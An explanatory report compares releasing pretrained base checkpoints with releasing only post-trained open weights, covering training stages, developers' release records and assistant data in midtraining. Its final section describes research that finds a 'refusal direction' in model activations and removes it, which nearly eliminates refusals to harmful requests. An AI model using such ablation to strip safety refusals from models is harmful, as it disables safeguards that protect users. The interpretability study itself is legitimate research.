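# Releasing pretrained base checkpoints versus only post-trained open weights

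## What a base checkpoint is and what post-training changes

A base checkpoint is the state of a language model at the end of pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict text. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, already contain most of the finished model's information about language and the world. The developer normally goes on to train the model to follow instructions, decline some requests, reason at length and use tools. This second phase, post-training, produces the weights used in chat assistants. Some developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, publish both the base checkpoint and the post-trained weights, while others publish only the post-trained weights. The choice matters to people who want a downloaded model to act on values other than its developer's, because it determines whether they can start from the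 base checkpoint or only from the post-trained weights.

### Next-token prediction

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) illustrates this with the phrase "The study found that". A model might give 8 percent to "participants", 6 percent to "women", 5 percent to "men" and 3 percent to "students", and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. To produce text, the software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the phrase and runs the model again.

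Pretraining adjusts the weights so that real text receives high probability. For a text of $T$ tokens, $x_1$ to $x_T$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, given everything before it. If the text in Barolo's example went on with "participants", that position would add about 2.5 to the loss (the negative natural logarithm of 0.08). "Students" would add about 3.5. Training nudges the weights to lower the sum, over and over, across trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label anything, since the text itself supplies the right answer at each position.

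The formula has no term for truth or decency. A model lowers its loss by matching whatever its training text contains. Barolo notes that base models therefore reproduce misinformation and toxic language along with everything else.

Some base checkpoints come from a variant of this procedure. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how the French company Mistral AI cut a 24-billion-parameter parent model down to 14, 8 and 3 billion parameters, and trained each smaller model to match the parent's whole distribution over next tokens, a technique called distillation. Distillation alone worked better than combining it with the ordinary next-token loss. The resulting models are still text predictors, and Mistral AI publishes them as base models.

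### The usual sequence of training

Most developers of current open models go through some version of these stages:

- Pretraining: the developer feeds in trillions of tokens of web pages, books, code and papers, and the model acquires its knowledge, its fluency and its broad abilities.
- Midtraining: the developer continues with a much smaller, selected set, heavy in mathematics, code and question answering and often including instructions, which strengthens those abilities and prepares the model for what follows.
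- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT): the developer feeds in prompts with example responses, and the model learns to reproduce the responses, so that it answers a prompt where it would earlier have continued it.
- Preference optimization: the developer feeds in two or more responses to the same prompt with a judgment of which is better, and the model shifts toward the kind of response that the judges favored.
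- Reinforcement learning (RL): the developer supplies prompts and a way of scoring, the model generates its own attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely, which mostly improves reasoning, coding and the use of tools.

A base checkpoint usually means the weights after midtraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, was trained. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, midtraining used 100 billion, and a further stage on long documents used 50 or 100 billion. For the 32-billion-parameter model, these stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 graphics processors. SFT, preference optimization and RL together took about nine days, including repeated runs to find good settings. Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, therefore took about a sixth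 of the total training time. However, Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, the opening of a course on post-training, sees developers spending more compute on every stage and shifting the balance toward RL.

SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, summed only over the tokens of the response. Preference optimization needs a different one. A common choice is direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

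Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the better response and $y_l$ the worse one; $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, so $g(y)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much probability a response has gained since then. The loss falls when the better response gains more on this scale than the worse one. RL in its classic form also keeps a frozen copy and maximizes the expected score minus $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, a penalty that grows as the model drifts from where it started. Both objectives therefore measure change from the starting model, which is the developer's finished assistant if a group runs its own preference stage on that assistant, or a model the group fine-tuned itself if it started from a base checkpoint.

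The order of stages varies, and developers can train several models from one base checkpoint. Mistral AI made the Instruct versions of Ministral 3 with SFT followed by preference optimization. For the Reasoning versions, it went back to the base checkpoint and ran SFT on worked reasoning, then RL, then preference optimization. In part of that RL stage, a language model scored each attempt by the share of items it met on a written checklist, so RL can train a model on judgments about good conduct as well as on right answers in mathematics. The Olmo 3 family includes models that skip SFT and preference optimization and go straight from the base to RL.

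### One prompt, two models

Lambert gives two related models the same unfinished sentence, "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Meta's base checkpoint of Llama 3.1 405B continues with "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush", then goes on to John McCain and his seat in the Senate. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training Llama, replies that "George W. Bush was the president of the United States in 2006", adds the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models name the right president, but the base model continues the prompt as if it were the start of a document, perhaps a list of office-holders, while the post-trained model answers it as if it were a question.

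Barolo repeated the comparison on a much smaller scale, with the 3-billion-parameter Ministral 3 on a local machine, and found the same difference. The base version treated an instruction as text to complete, while the Instruct version responded to it.

A base checkpoint can answer questions too, if the prompt makes an answer the likely continuation. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to write out a few trivia questions with their answers and end on a new question. After post-training, a model can answer a question without this setup.

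Researchers disagree about how much else post-training changes. The 2023 paper *LIMA*, which Lambert quotes, argued that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that alignment only teaches it which format to use with people. The Ministral 3 results are some evidence against the strong form of that view. The 14-billion-parameter base scores 67.6 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the Instruct version scores 90.4. The two tests were set up differently, so the gap is only a rough measure, but some of the gain may well be new ability, because during SFT the small model learned from the outputs of Mistral Medium 3, a stronger model than its pretraining parent. The disagreement matters for a model's values because an outsider should be able to replace the developer's post-training cheaply if it only selects a manner of speaking, whereas more of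 the developer's work will survive if it changes the model more deeply.

### Giving a model other values

Value re-specification is when someone other than the developer changes which values, priorities and refusals a model acts on. For example, a religious community that runs its own schools might want an assistant for its members, who will ask whether a believer may lend at interest, what a daughter owes a father who left her, and how to vote on a measure to legalize assisted dying. The community wants the assistant to reason from the community's own texts and teachers, whereas a commercial assistant would more likely set out several viewpoints. It also wants the model to refuse by the community's rules. The model might decline to rule on a particular divorce and send the couple to a recognized authority, and it might speak freely about a subject that the developer's assistant avoids. The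 community also wants these changes to last. The depth of re-specification is how far the new values hold in unfamiliar situations, under further training and across everything the model writes, from a one-line reply to a term's lesson plans.

If the community starts from post-trained weights, its model already has settled ways of answering such questions. Barolo warns that post-training pulls a model toward the preferences and cultural norms of particular annotators, and away from non-Western perspectives and views outside the mainstream. Stoltz and colleagues also ask whose preferences preference training reflects, and they raise much the same question about moral benchmarks. They trace the moral questions in MMLU, a widely used test of language models, to scenarios from the forum site Reddit and from paid crowd workers. As far as they can tell, cases were classed as clear based on agreement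 among five to seven workers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain, with a later check by ten in India. Developers use this test to score models, not to train them, but it illustrates how few people's judgments can determine what is treated as general morality.

A base checkpoint also has leanings, which come from its training data. Common Crawl, the web archive behind most training sets, is nearly half English in a typical month, and Stoltz and colleagues add that younger men wrote a disproportionate share of its text. The community would have to work against those leanings whether it started from the base checkpoint or the post-trained model. Starting from the base checkpoint would let it avoid most of the preferred answers and refusals that the developer adds later, but not all of them, because midtraining now often includes some assistant-style data.

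Developers recommend base checkpoints for this kind of work. Mistral AI's *Ministral 3 3B Base 2512*, the page that accompanies the smallest of these models, calls the base version ideal for custom post-training and recommends the Instruct version to people who want a chatbot. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) follows that advice. It trains a model to label proteins in a strict format, and it starts from the base so that fine-tuning would not compete with earlier instruction tuning. This argument concerns the format of a narrow task and may not carry over unchanged to moral and political answers, which range much more widely.

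The community would probably not retrain every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$. For a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix, a rank of 16 means training about 98,000 numbers instead of 9.4 million. The owner can store $B$ and $A$ separately from the original weights and swap them for another pair.

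### What a release can contain

A developer who publishes a model can include any of the following:

- the base checkpoint
- the post-trained weights, sometimes in several versions
- stage checkpoints, which are the weights after each separate stage of training
- the data for some or all of the stages
- the recipes, meaning the training code, the settings and the logs

A model counts as open-weight if its weights are released. Stoltz and colleagues reserve "open source" for releases that include the whole workflow, with data and code. Olmo 3 is released this way, and Ettinger and colleagues argue for doing so because it lets people intervene at any stage of a model's development, not only at the end. A checkpoint from just after SFT would be a useful middle option for the community, since the model already follows instructions but has not yet gone through the developer's preference stage.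 If the SFT data were also released, the community could remove the examples it objects to and rerun SFT.

Models other than Olmo 3 also have stage checkpoints. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists five for the smallest OLMo 2 model, from the base through SFT, DPO and RL to the final assistant. It also lists chains in which the stages come from different organizations. For example, Mistral AI published the base model Mistral 7B, and a team at Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, published an SFT version and the finished assistant, Zephyr. *Coopshift* (2026) assembled 21 published checkpoints from seven lineages, with a base, an SFT and a preference-trained or RL-trained checkpoint from each, and encountered a problem with InternLM2. Its developer published two pretrained checkpoints, and the SFT model descends from the one that did not go through additional pretraining.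 To find out what post-training changed, researchers have to compare the assistant with the base checkpoint it was actually trained from.

Vendors also use the word "base" for any model that customers can build on, which adds to the confusion. In July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, quotes the company's description of it as "a good open-weights base for customization". But Techzine reports that its training covered following instructions, reasoning and agentic tasks, and according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the final phase used data generated by other open models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Inkling is therefore a post-trained model, and a community that fine-tuned it would be altering an assistant the company had already shaped. Below, "base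 checkpoint" always means weights from before assistant training, whatever the vendor calls them.

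## Which developers publish base checkpoints

Developers of open-weight models differ in whether they publish base checkpoints. Google, Mistral AI and DeepSeek have published them alongside their post-trained models. OpenAI published only the post-trained versions of its gpt-oss models. Alibaba and Moonshot AI have stopped publishing base checkpoints for their largest models.

A published base checkpoint is easy to confirm because it has its own download page. Confirming that a developer withheld one is harder, because developers usually keep the base and the post-trained model in separate repositories, and a page about the post-trained model may not mention the base. The best evidence that a base was withheld is a plain statement from someone who looked, or the developer's own list of repositories on a known date.

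### Alibaba's Qwen models

In September 2024, Alibaba's Qwen team published base checkpoints for Qwen2.5 up to the largest size, 72 billion parameters. Qwen3 followed in April 2025 with eight models. Six were dense models, which use every parameter for every token, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The other two were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. One had 30 billion parameters with 3 billion active, and the other had 235 billion with 22 billion active.

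Alibaba did not release the bases of its 32-billion and 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, according to a correction in the Interconnects newsletter article *Qwen 3* (2025). The article had first reported that the models came with base versions, and the correction was added on May 4, within a week of publication. In July, when Moonshot AI compared the base of its new model, Kimi K2, with other open bases, it used Qwen2.5-72B, from the previous generation, because the Qwen3-235B base was not available. Moonshot AI gives that reason in a footnote to its model card, which survives in a copy, Unsloth's *Kimi K2*.

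Alibaba has the base checkpoints it withheld, and it tested at least one of them. In its release post, it reported that Qwen3-32B-Base performed about as well as Qwen2.5-72B-Base. According to Interconnects, only the two models whose bases were withheld, with 32 billion and 235 billion parameters, went through the full post-training sequence of SFT on worked reasoning, a large RL stage for reasoning and a final stage of preference-based RL. The six smaller models probably learned mostly by imitating the outputs of the larger ones.

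Qwen3.5 came out in February 2026, led by a model with 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. On that model's page, Qwen describes the repository as containing the weights of "the post-trained model" and mentions no base of that size. Smaller versions followed within weeks, and at least some of them have bases. Qwen introduces Qwen3.5-9B-Base as a "pre-trained only" model for fine-tuning and research, unsuited to direct conversation. The same page later lists the training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training", but this is probably unedited template text, since the identical line appears on the 397-billion model's page. The introduction is the better guide because it was written for this repository.

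Alibaba itself still builds on pretrained weights. According to *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, Raschka's (2026) survey of early 2026 releases, the company made its coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next by giving the pretrained 80-billion-parameter Qwen3-Next more midtraining and post-training. Alibaba has never released base or post-trained weights for some of its models, including the trillion-parameter Qwen3-Max.

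There is little evidence about the later generations. In August 2026 Alibaba released two Qwen3.8 models, one with 27 billion parameters and one with 2.4 trillion. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B* (2026) covers both and mentions no base checkpoint for either. This is weak evidence that none was released, because Alibaba counts more than 460 published Qwen models and a short news report could easily leave one out. It is also unclear whether Qwen3.6, the generation in between, came with base checkpoints.

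### Moonshot AI's Kimi models

In July 2025, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, in both base and post-trained versions. It recommended the base version to people "who want full control for fine-tuning and custom solutions". K2-Base is still available, but Moonshot has not published base versions of K2's successors. On May 26, 2026, its repository list had four models under Kimi K2: the base, two Instruct versions and a reasoning version. Under Kimi K2.5 it had two post-trained models, K2.5 and the newer K2.6.

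K2-Base cannot substitute for the missing base of K2.5. According to a passage Raschka quotes from the K2.5 technical report, Moonshot AI made K2.5 by pretraining K2 further on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed images and text. K2 had been pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so about half of K2.5's total pretraining came after K2. Unlike K2, which handles only text, K2.5 also accepts images. Subtracting K2-Base from K2.5 would therefore give a weight difference that mixes the effects of post-training with those of the further pretraining. Researchers would have the same problem with InternLM2 if they picked the wrong checkpoint.

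Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2. Its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, offers a single set of weights, whereas the K2 card had a section on variants that listed the base first. The format of the K3 weights also shows that they are post-trained. From SFT onward, Moonshot AI trained K3 with its weights rounded to four bits each, so that the model would tolerate the rounding in use, and it published the weights in that form. At four bits, 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, which leaves no room for a second full copy. A base stored at 16 bits per parameter would need 5.6 terabytes. The main repository therefore holds only the finished model, although the base could be in a separate repository.

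The successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is currently the strongest open-weight model on at least one broad index. Moonshot AI put its weights on Hugging Face in early November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as "3T-class", meaning about three trillion parameters. It is unclear whether the company also released a base checkpoint.

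### DeepSeek and the other developers

Unlike Alibaba and Moonshot AI, DeepSeek has kept publishing base checkpoints alongside its post-trained models. It released the base of DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, in December 2024. The model card for DeepSeek V4, released in April 2026, lists post-trained and base versions of both V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, and V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion. V4-Pro-Base is the largest base checkpoint with a clearly documented release.

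It is also much better than DeepSeek's earlier bases. It scores 73.5 percent on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 65.5 percent for the V3.2 base. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, it scores 55.2 percent, compared with 28.3 percent. DeepSeek was therefore publishing its newest and strongest pretrained weights, which is evidence against the claim that developers have stopped releasing strong bases.

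Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, published the 355-billion-parameter base of GLM-4.5 in July 2025. The evidence about its later models is only indirect. When the American start-up Arcee AI released its 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large in January 2026, it compared its base with GLM-4.5's, although GLM-4.7 had been out since December. Raschka assumes that Arcee chose an older rival because "many companies only share their fine-tuned models these days". This is a passing guess about Arcee's reasons, but Moonshot AI had faced the same problem with Qwen3 half a year earlier. Zhipu has since released the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5, followed by GLM-5.2 and, in August 2026, GLM-5.3.

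Three American companies have released, or seem to have released, only post-trained models. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, in sizes of about 120 and 20 billion parameters. According to EMARKETER's *OpenAI joins AWS ranks with new open-weight models*, the release contained only the final trained parameters. The article's main point is that OpenAI kept its code and data private, but the wording also excludes a base model. For Inkling, Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) has a table of the memory needed for "each Inkling checkpoint". It lists a 975-billion-parameter model and a 276-billion-parameter one, each at full and reduced precision, but no base. The newest case is Ergo, which Amazon (2026) released on December 1 as an agentic reasoning model that customers can adapt with their own data. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026)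 puts its size at 1.1 trillion parameters. It is unclear whether Amazon also offers a base.

Several developers of smaller models routinely publish base checkpoints. Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025 in pretrained and instruction-tuned versions with up to 27 billion parameters. The Swiss universities behind Apertus did the same in September 2025 with models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Nvidia published a base for Nemotron 3 Nano, and Lambert (2026) says in the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* that the company also releases much, but not all, of the data behind its Nemotron models. Cohere released its multilingual Tiny Aya, with 3.35 billion parameters, in February 2026 as a base and four post-trained versions.

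Microsoft released the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 in December 2024 only as a post-trained model. xAI released only the base checkpoint for its first open model, the 314-billion-parameter Grok-1, in March 2024, and only the post-trained model for its second, Grok-2, in August 2025.

### The releases in order

The table below lists the main releases by month. "No" means a source reports that the developer released no base checkpoint, or a dated list of the developer's checkpoints lacks one. "None named" is weaker evidence, meaning a model page or article covers the release but mentions only post-trained weights. "Unclear" means the evidence does not settle whether the developer released a base checkpoint.

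| Model | Month | Total parameters | Base published? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 405B | Yes | Lambert |
| Qwen2.5 | September 2024 | 72B | Yes | Unsloth |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 671B | Yes | Unsloth |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 400B | Yes | Unsloth |
| Qwen3, six smaller models | April 2025 | 0.6B to 30B | Yes | Interconnects |
| Qwen3, two largest models | April 2025 | 32B and 235B | No (May 2025) | Interconnects |
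| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1T | Yes | Moonshot AI |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 355B | Yes | Raschka |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | about 120B and 20B | No (August 2025) | EMARKETER |
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | 32B | Yes | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Ministral 3 | December 2025 | 3B to 14B | Yes | Mistral AI |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 355B | None named | Raschka |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 1T | No (May 26, 2026) | Moonshot AI |
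| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744B | None named | Raschka |
| MiniMax M2.5 | February 2026 | 230B | None named | Raschka |
| Tiny Aya | February 2026 | 3.35B | Yes | Raschka |
| Qwen3.5, largest model | February 2026 | 397B | None named | Qwen |
| Qwen3.5, small model | early 2026 | 9B | Yes | Qwen |
| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | 284B and 1.6T | Yes | DeepSeek |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 1.1T | No (May 26, 2026) | Moonshot AI |
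| Inkling | July 2026 | 975B and 276B | No (2026) | Hugging Face |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8T | None named | Moonshot AI |
| Qwen3.8 | August 2026 | 27B and 2.4T | None named | eWeek |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | not given | Unclear | Lambert |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | about 3T | Unclear | TechNode |
| Ergo | December 2026 | 1.1T | Unclear | Slashdot |

### By size within a family

If developers withhold base checkpoints because a model is strong, the larger models in a family should lack one more often than the smaller ones. Qwen3 fits this pattern. Its six models with a published base have at most 30 billion total and 14 billion active parameters, while the two without one have at least 32 billion total and 22 billion active. Qwen3.5 appears to fit it too, with a base at 9 billion parameters and none named at 397 billion.

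No other family in the table splits this way. DeepSeek published the bases of both V4 models, although the larger has more than five times as many parameters as the smaller. Mistral AI published the bases of all three sizes of Ministral 3, and Thinking Machines Lab published no base for either size of Inkling. The evidence for a size limit within families therefore comes from one company. Even there, size may not be the reason, because the two Qwen3 models without a base are also the only two with the full post-training sequence. Eight models are too few to separate these explanations.

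A comparison across families has the same weakness. The three models in the table that are larger than DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base (the large Qwen3.8 model, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro) have no documented base. But they come from Alibaba, which had already stopped publishing the bases of its largest models at 235 billion parameters, and Moonshot AI, which had stopped at one trillion. The developer predicts whether a base is published at least as well as model size does.

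### By date within a developer

Comparing successive flagships from the same developer gives better evidence that developers are pulling back from publishing base checkpoints. Alibaba published the base of its largest open model in September 2024 but withheld the base of its largest open model in April 2025, and none of its later flagships has a documented base. Moonshot AI published a base in July 2025 but none for its next two models. Zhipu's last documented base dates from July 2025. xAI went from releasing only a base to releasing only a post-trained model.

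DeepSeek published base checkpoints for its flagship models in December 2024 and April 2026. Mistral AI has published bases from Mistral 7B in 2023 to Ministral 3 at the end of 2025, and the Allen Institute for AI has done so throughout its Olmo series. Meta published bases for Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, but it is unclear whether it published one for its newer open model, Muse Spark Open.

Four developers, then, seem to have moved away from publishing flagship bases, and at least three still publish them. None of these developers has gone from withholding bases to publishing them. The evidence for the four is uneven. For Alibaba, it consists of a specialist's explicit correction and a competitor's footnote, and for Moonshot AI, the company's own repository list. The case of Zhipu rests on an inference from what another company chose as a comparison. xAI has only two releases to compare, and it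 released Grok-1 in a form that almost no other developer has used for a model of that size.

The change also shows in the links Lambert attached to a timeline of 18 key open-weight releases. The first seven, from LLaMA in February 2023 to Llama 3.1 in July 2024, link to pretrained weights. The other eleven, from DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 onward, link to post-trained models, though at least three of them (DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5) had a base that Lambert could have linked to. The timeline therefore mostly records a change in which weights people treat as the model. In 2023 an open release was usually a set of pretrained weights for others to build on, and by 2025 it was usually a reasoning assistant, with the base as an optional extra. A developer that leaves out the base now attracts less notice, which may be why nobody remarked on the missing Qwen3 bases for several days.

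### Among today's strongest open-weight models

The third test is how many of the ten strongest open-weight models available now have a published base. No agreed list of ten exists, but three rankings together come close to one. Amazon compared Ergo with seven other leading open-weight models: Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3, Mistral Large 4, Muse Spark Open, Beam, Inkling 2 Small and Nemotron 3 Ultra. Adding two strong models missing from that comparison, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and the largest Qwen3.8 model, makes ten. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, placed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with GLM-5.3 at the top of the released open weights in October. The Qwen model ranked 26th in the week to November 22 on Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026).

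None of the ten has a confirmed base checkpoint for that exact model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash comes closest, since DeepSeek published a base for V4-Flash in April, but it is unclear whether V4.1 Flash descends from that base without further pretraining. Some updates do include more pretraining, such as Kimi K2.5, which added trillions of tokens. Counting the V4-Flash base as the base for V4.1 Flash would be generous, and would bring the total to one.

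The true figure may be higher. Mistral AI, Meta and Nvidia, which made Mistral Large 4, Muse Spark Open and Nemotron 3 Ultra, have all published bases for earlier models. If all three did the same for these models, the count would rise to four in ten. The count also depends on which models are listed. Nemotron 3 Ultra hardly belongs among the strongest, since it scored only 3.7 percent on DeepSWE, a coding test where Ergo scored 74.2. Kimi K3 would be a better tenth member because Arena's voters ranked it above K3.1 Pro. Replacing Nemotron with K3 would lower the maximum to three in ten, because no source mentions a base for K3.

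On this count, most of the strongest open-weight models probably have no published base, but the result could change if two or three developers turned out to have released one. All three tests draw on about a dozen developers. Only two of these, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, are firmly documented as having published the base of one flagship model and then withheld the base of the next. Their decisions matter disproportionately because their models are among the strongest and most widely used, but each company could reverse course with a single release.

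So far, a group that wants to start from a base has had to use an older model. The strongest base with a documented release is DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, from April 2026. By the measure used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the strongest open-weight model of any kind is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out more than six months later, on November 4. The gap in ability varies by task. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the finished V4-Pro scored 90.1 percent and Kimi K3 scored 93.5. On BrowseComp, which tests long web searches, they scored 83.4 and 91.2. Each company ran these tests under its own conditions and on finished models, so the scores are only a rough guide to how the underlying bases compare. They suggest that a group starting from DeepSeek's base would give up little in scientific knowledge but more in long tasks with tools, where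 results depend heavily on post-training that the group would have to do itself.

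## How much assistant training is already in a base checkpoint

Many checkpoints labeled "base" have already been trained on instructions, dialogues and worked reasoning. Developers add this material during midtraining, before they save the base checkpoint, and some do not disclose how much they used. A group that starts from a base checkpoint to avoid the behavior of another organization's assistant may therefore still inherit some of it.

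### What developers add during midtraining

Midtraining has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out. *OctoThinker* (2025) reports that the term first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. Because the stage has no agreed limits, a developer can label a checkpoint "base" regardless of what its midtraining included.

The Allen Institute for AI published its whole midtraining mix for Olmo 3. Of the 100 billion tokens, 5 billion came from Flan, a collection of language tasks phrased as instructions, and 1.1 billion came from the SFT data for Tülu 3, the institute's earlier assistant. The mix also included worked reasoning, some of which the institute generated with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Flan and the Tülu 3 data made up about 6 percent of midtraining but only about 0.1 percent of all the text the model had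 been trained on by then. Ettinger and colleagues cite research finding that models memorize most strongly near the end of training, so these two sets may have more influence than their share of the text suggests.

Other developers use more assistant data. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a midtraining stage of about 60 billion tokens, of which 40 percent is reasoning, 30 percent is code and software agents, and 30 percent is general chat. The chat portion, about 18 billion tokens, includes multi-turn dialogues and instruction following. It probably affects the model's values more than the other two portions do, because people ask for advice and opinions much more often in general conversation than in mathematics or code.

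Developers include this data partly because it improves the base model itself. Ettinger and colleagues ran midtraining with and without the instructions and worked reasoning, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Adding the data raised the average score on their tests for base models from 48.8 to 50.7. Mathematics improved the most, from 43.1 to 48.7, and every other category improved too.

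Instruction data also prepares the model for post-training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that when about 1 percent of the training samples are instructions, the model later needs much less SFT and RL is more effective. *PRISM* (2026) includes instruction data because earlier work found that a small amount stabilizes RL. RL can only reinforce good attempts that the model already makes occasionally, so it has little to reinforce in a base model that rarely gives a complete answer.

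In April 2025, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that what counts as a base model had become "very messy" because so much midtraining now includes instructions and reasoning. He also noted that no lab had published research on what makes a base model useful for other people's post-training. Developers presumably choose midtraining data to suit their own post-training, so outsiders get a base model prepared for an assistant they may not want.

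### The unanswered question about Qwen3.5-9B-Base

Chat software marks the start and end of each turn with special control tokens, and developers have to decide whether a base model should learn them. When Ettinger and colleagues included them in midtraining, the resulting models printed the tokens in their answers. Their score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, fell from 49.43 percent to 0, mainly because the scoring software could no longer read the answers. With the same chat layout written in ordinary text, the score was 46.02 percent. The team removed the tokens and separated the turns with blank lines.

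Alibaba's Qwen team made the opposite choice for Qwen3.5-9B-Base. It says it trained the control tokens so that people could fine-tune the model with LoRA in the official chat format without also training the embeddings, the table that gives each token its own list of numbers. The table has 248,320 rows of 4,096 numbers, or about a billion in total, so leaving it fixed saves a lot of memory. But a token's row becomes useful only if the training text contains that token, so the base must have seen text with chat markers, most likely dialogues. The team does not specify which text it used, how much, or who wrote the replies.

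The trained tokens also make it harder to dismiss the page's "Pre-training & Post-training" line as leftover template text. One user asked Qwen about the line on the model's discussion page because they wanted to build a complete post-training process from as clean a base as possible. They accepted midtraining on code, papers or web pages, but wanted to know whether the checkpoint had gone through SFT, preference optimization, safety training or tool-use training, or had learned from instructions and assistant replies during midtraining. The thread shows no answer from Qwen.

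### Testing how base checkpoints behave

Outsiders can still test a model when its developer does not describe the training data. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six base models on 500 questions from the MATH training set, without the chat template that normally marks who is speaking. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response answered the question, regardless of quality, or merely continued the text. The three Qwen2.5 models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, and the paper calls it "a nearly pure base model". The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with a suitable template.

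The Qwen models were also more accurate without a template. On five mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2 percent when it received only the question and 23.8 percent when four worked examples came first. An ordinary text predictor should do better with the examples. The same model scored 0.0 percent with the template that DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero, a reasoning model made by applying RL directly to a base model. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained the Qwen models on questions joined directly to their answers. This is supported by the fact that Alibaba is known to have used chat-style question-and-answer data in pretraining Qwen2.5-Math. However, a habit of answering mathematics questions is little evidence of a model's moral or political views.

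*Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a test of three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and their chat versions on 100 harmful requests. A response counted as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". The base models refused 48 percent of the requests on average, and the chat versions refused 90 percent. According to the post's summary, both kinds of model refused only 3 percent of harmless requests, so the base models were distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

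The researchers then checked whether base and chat models refuse in the same way internally. They averaged a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, over 32 harmful instructions and over 32 harmless ones. The difference between the averages gives a direction $\hat{r}$, which they removed from each activation $c$:

$$c' = c - (c \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

In Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, removing this direction almost eliminated the base models' refusals, even when the direction came from the chat models. Adding it made the base models refuse more than 88 percent of harmful requests. In both families, chat training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that the base models already had.

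Commenters on the post attributed the refusals partly to the developers' choice of data. Alibaba's report on Qwen2, the next generation, describes adding instruction data to pretraining, and Google filtered unsafe text out of the pretraining data for Gemma 2. But LLaMA 1, pretrained on text from before ChatGPT's release, also refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, and some were statements that it did not understand or could not help. They continued even after the refusal direction was removed.

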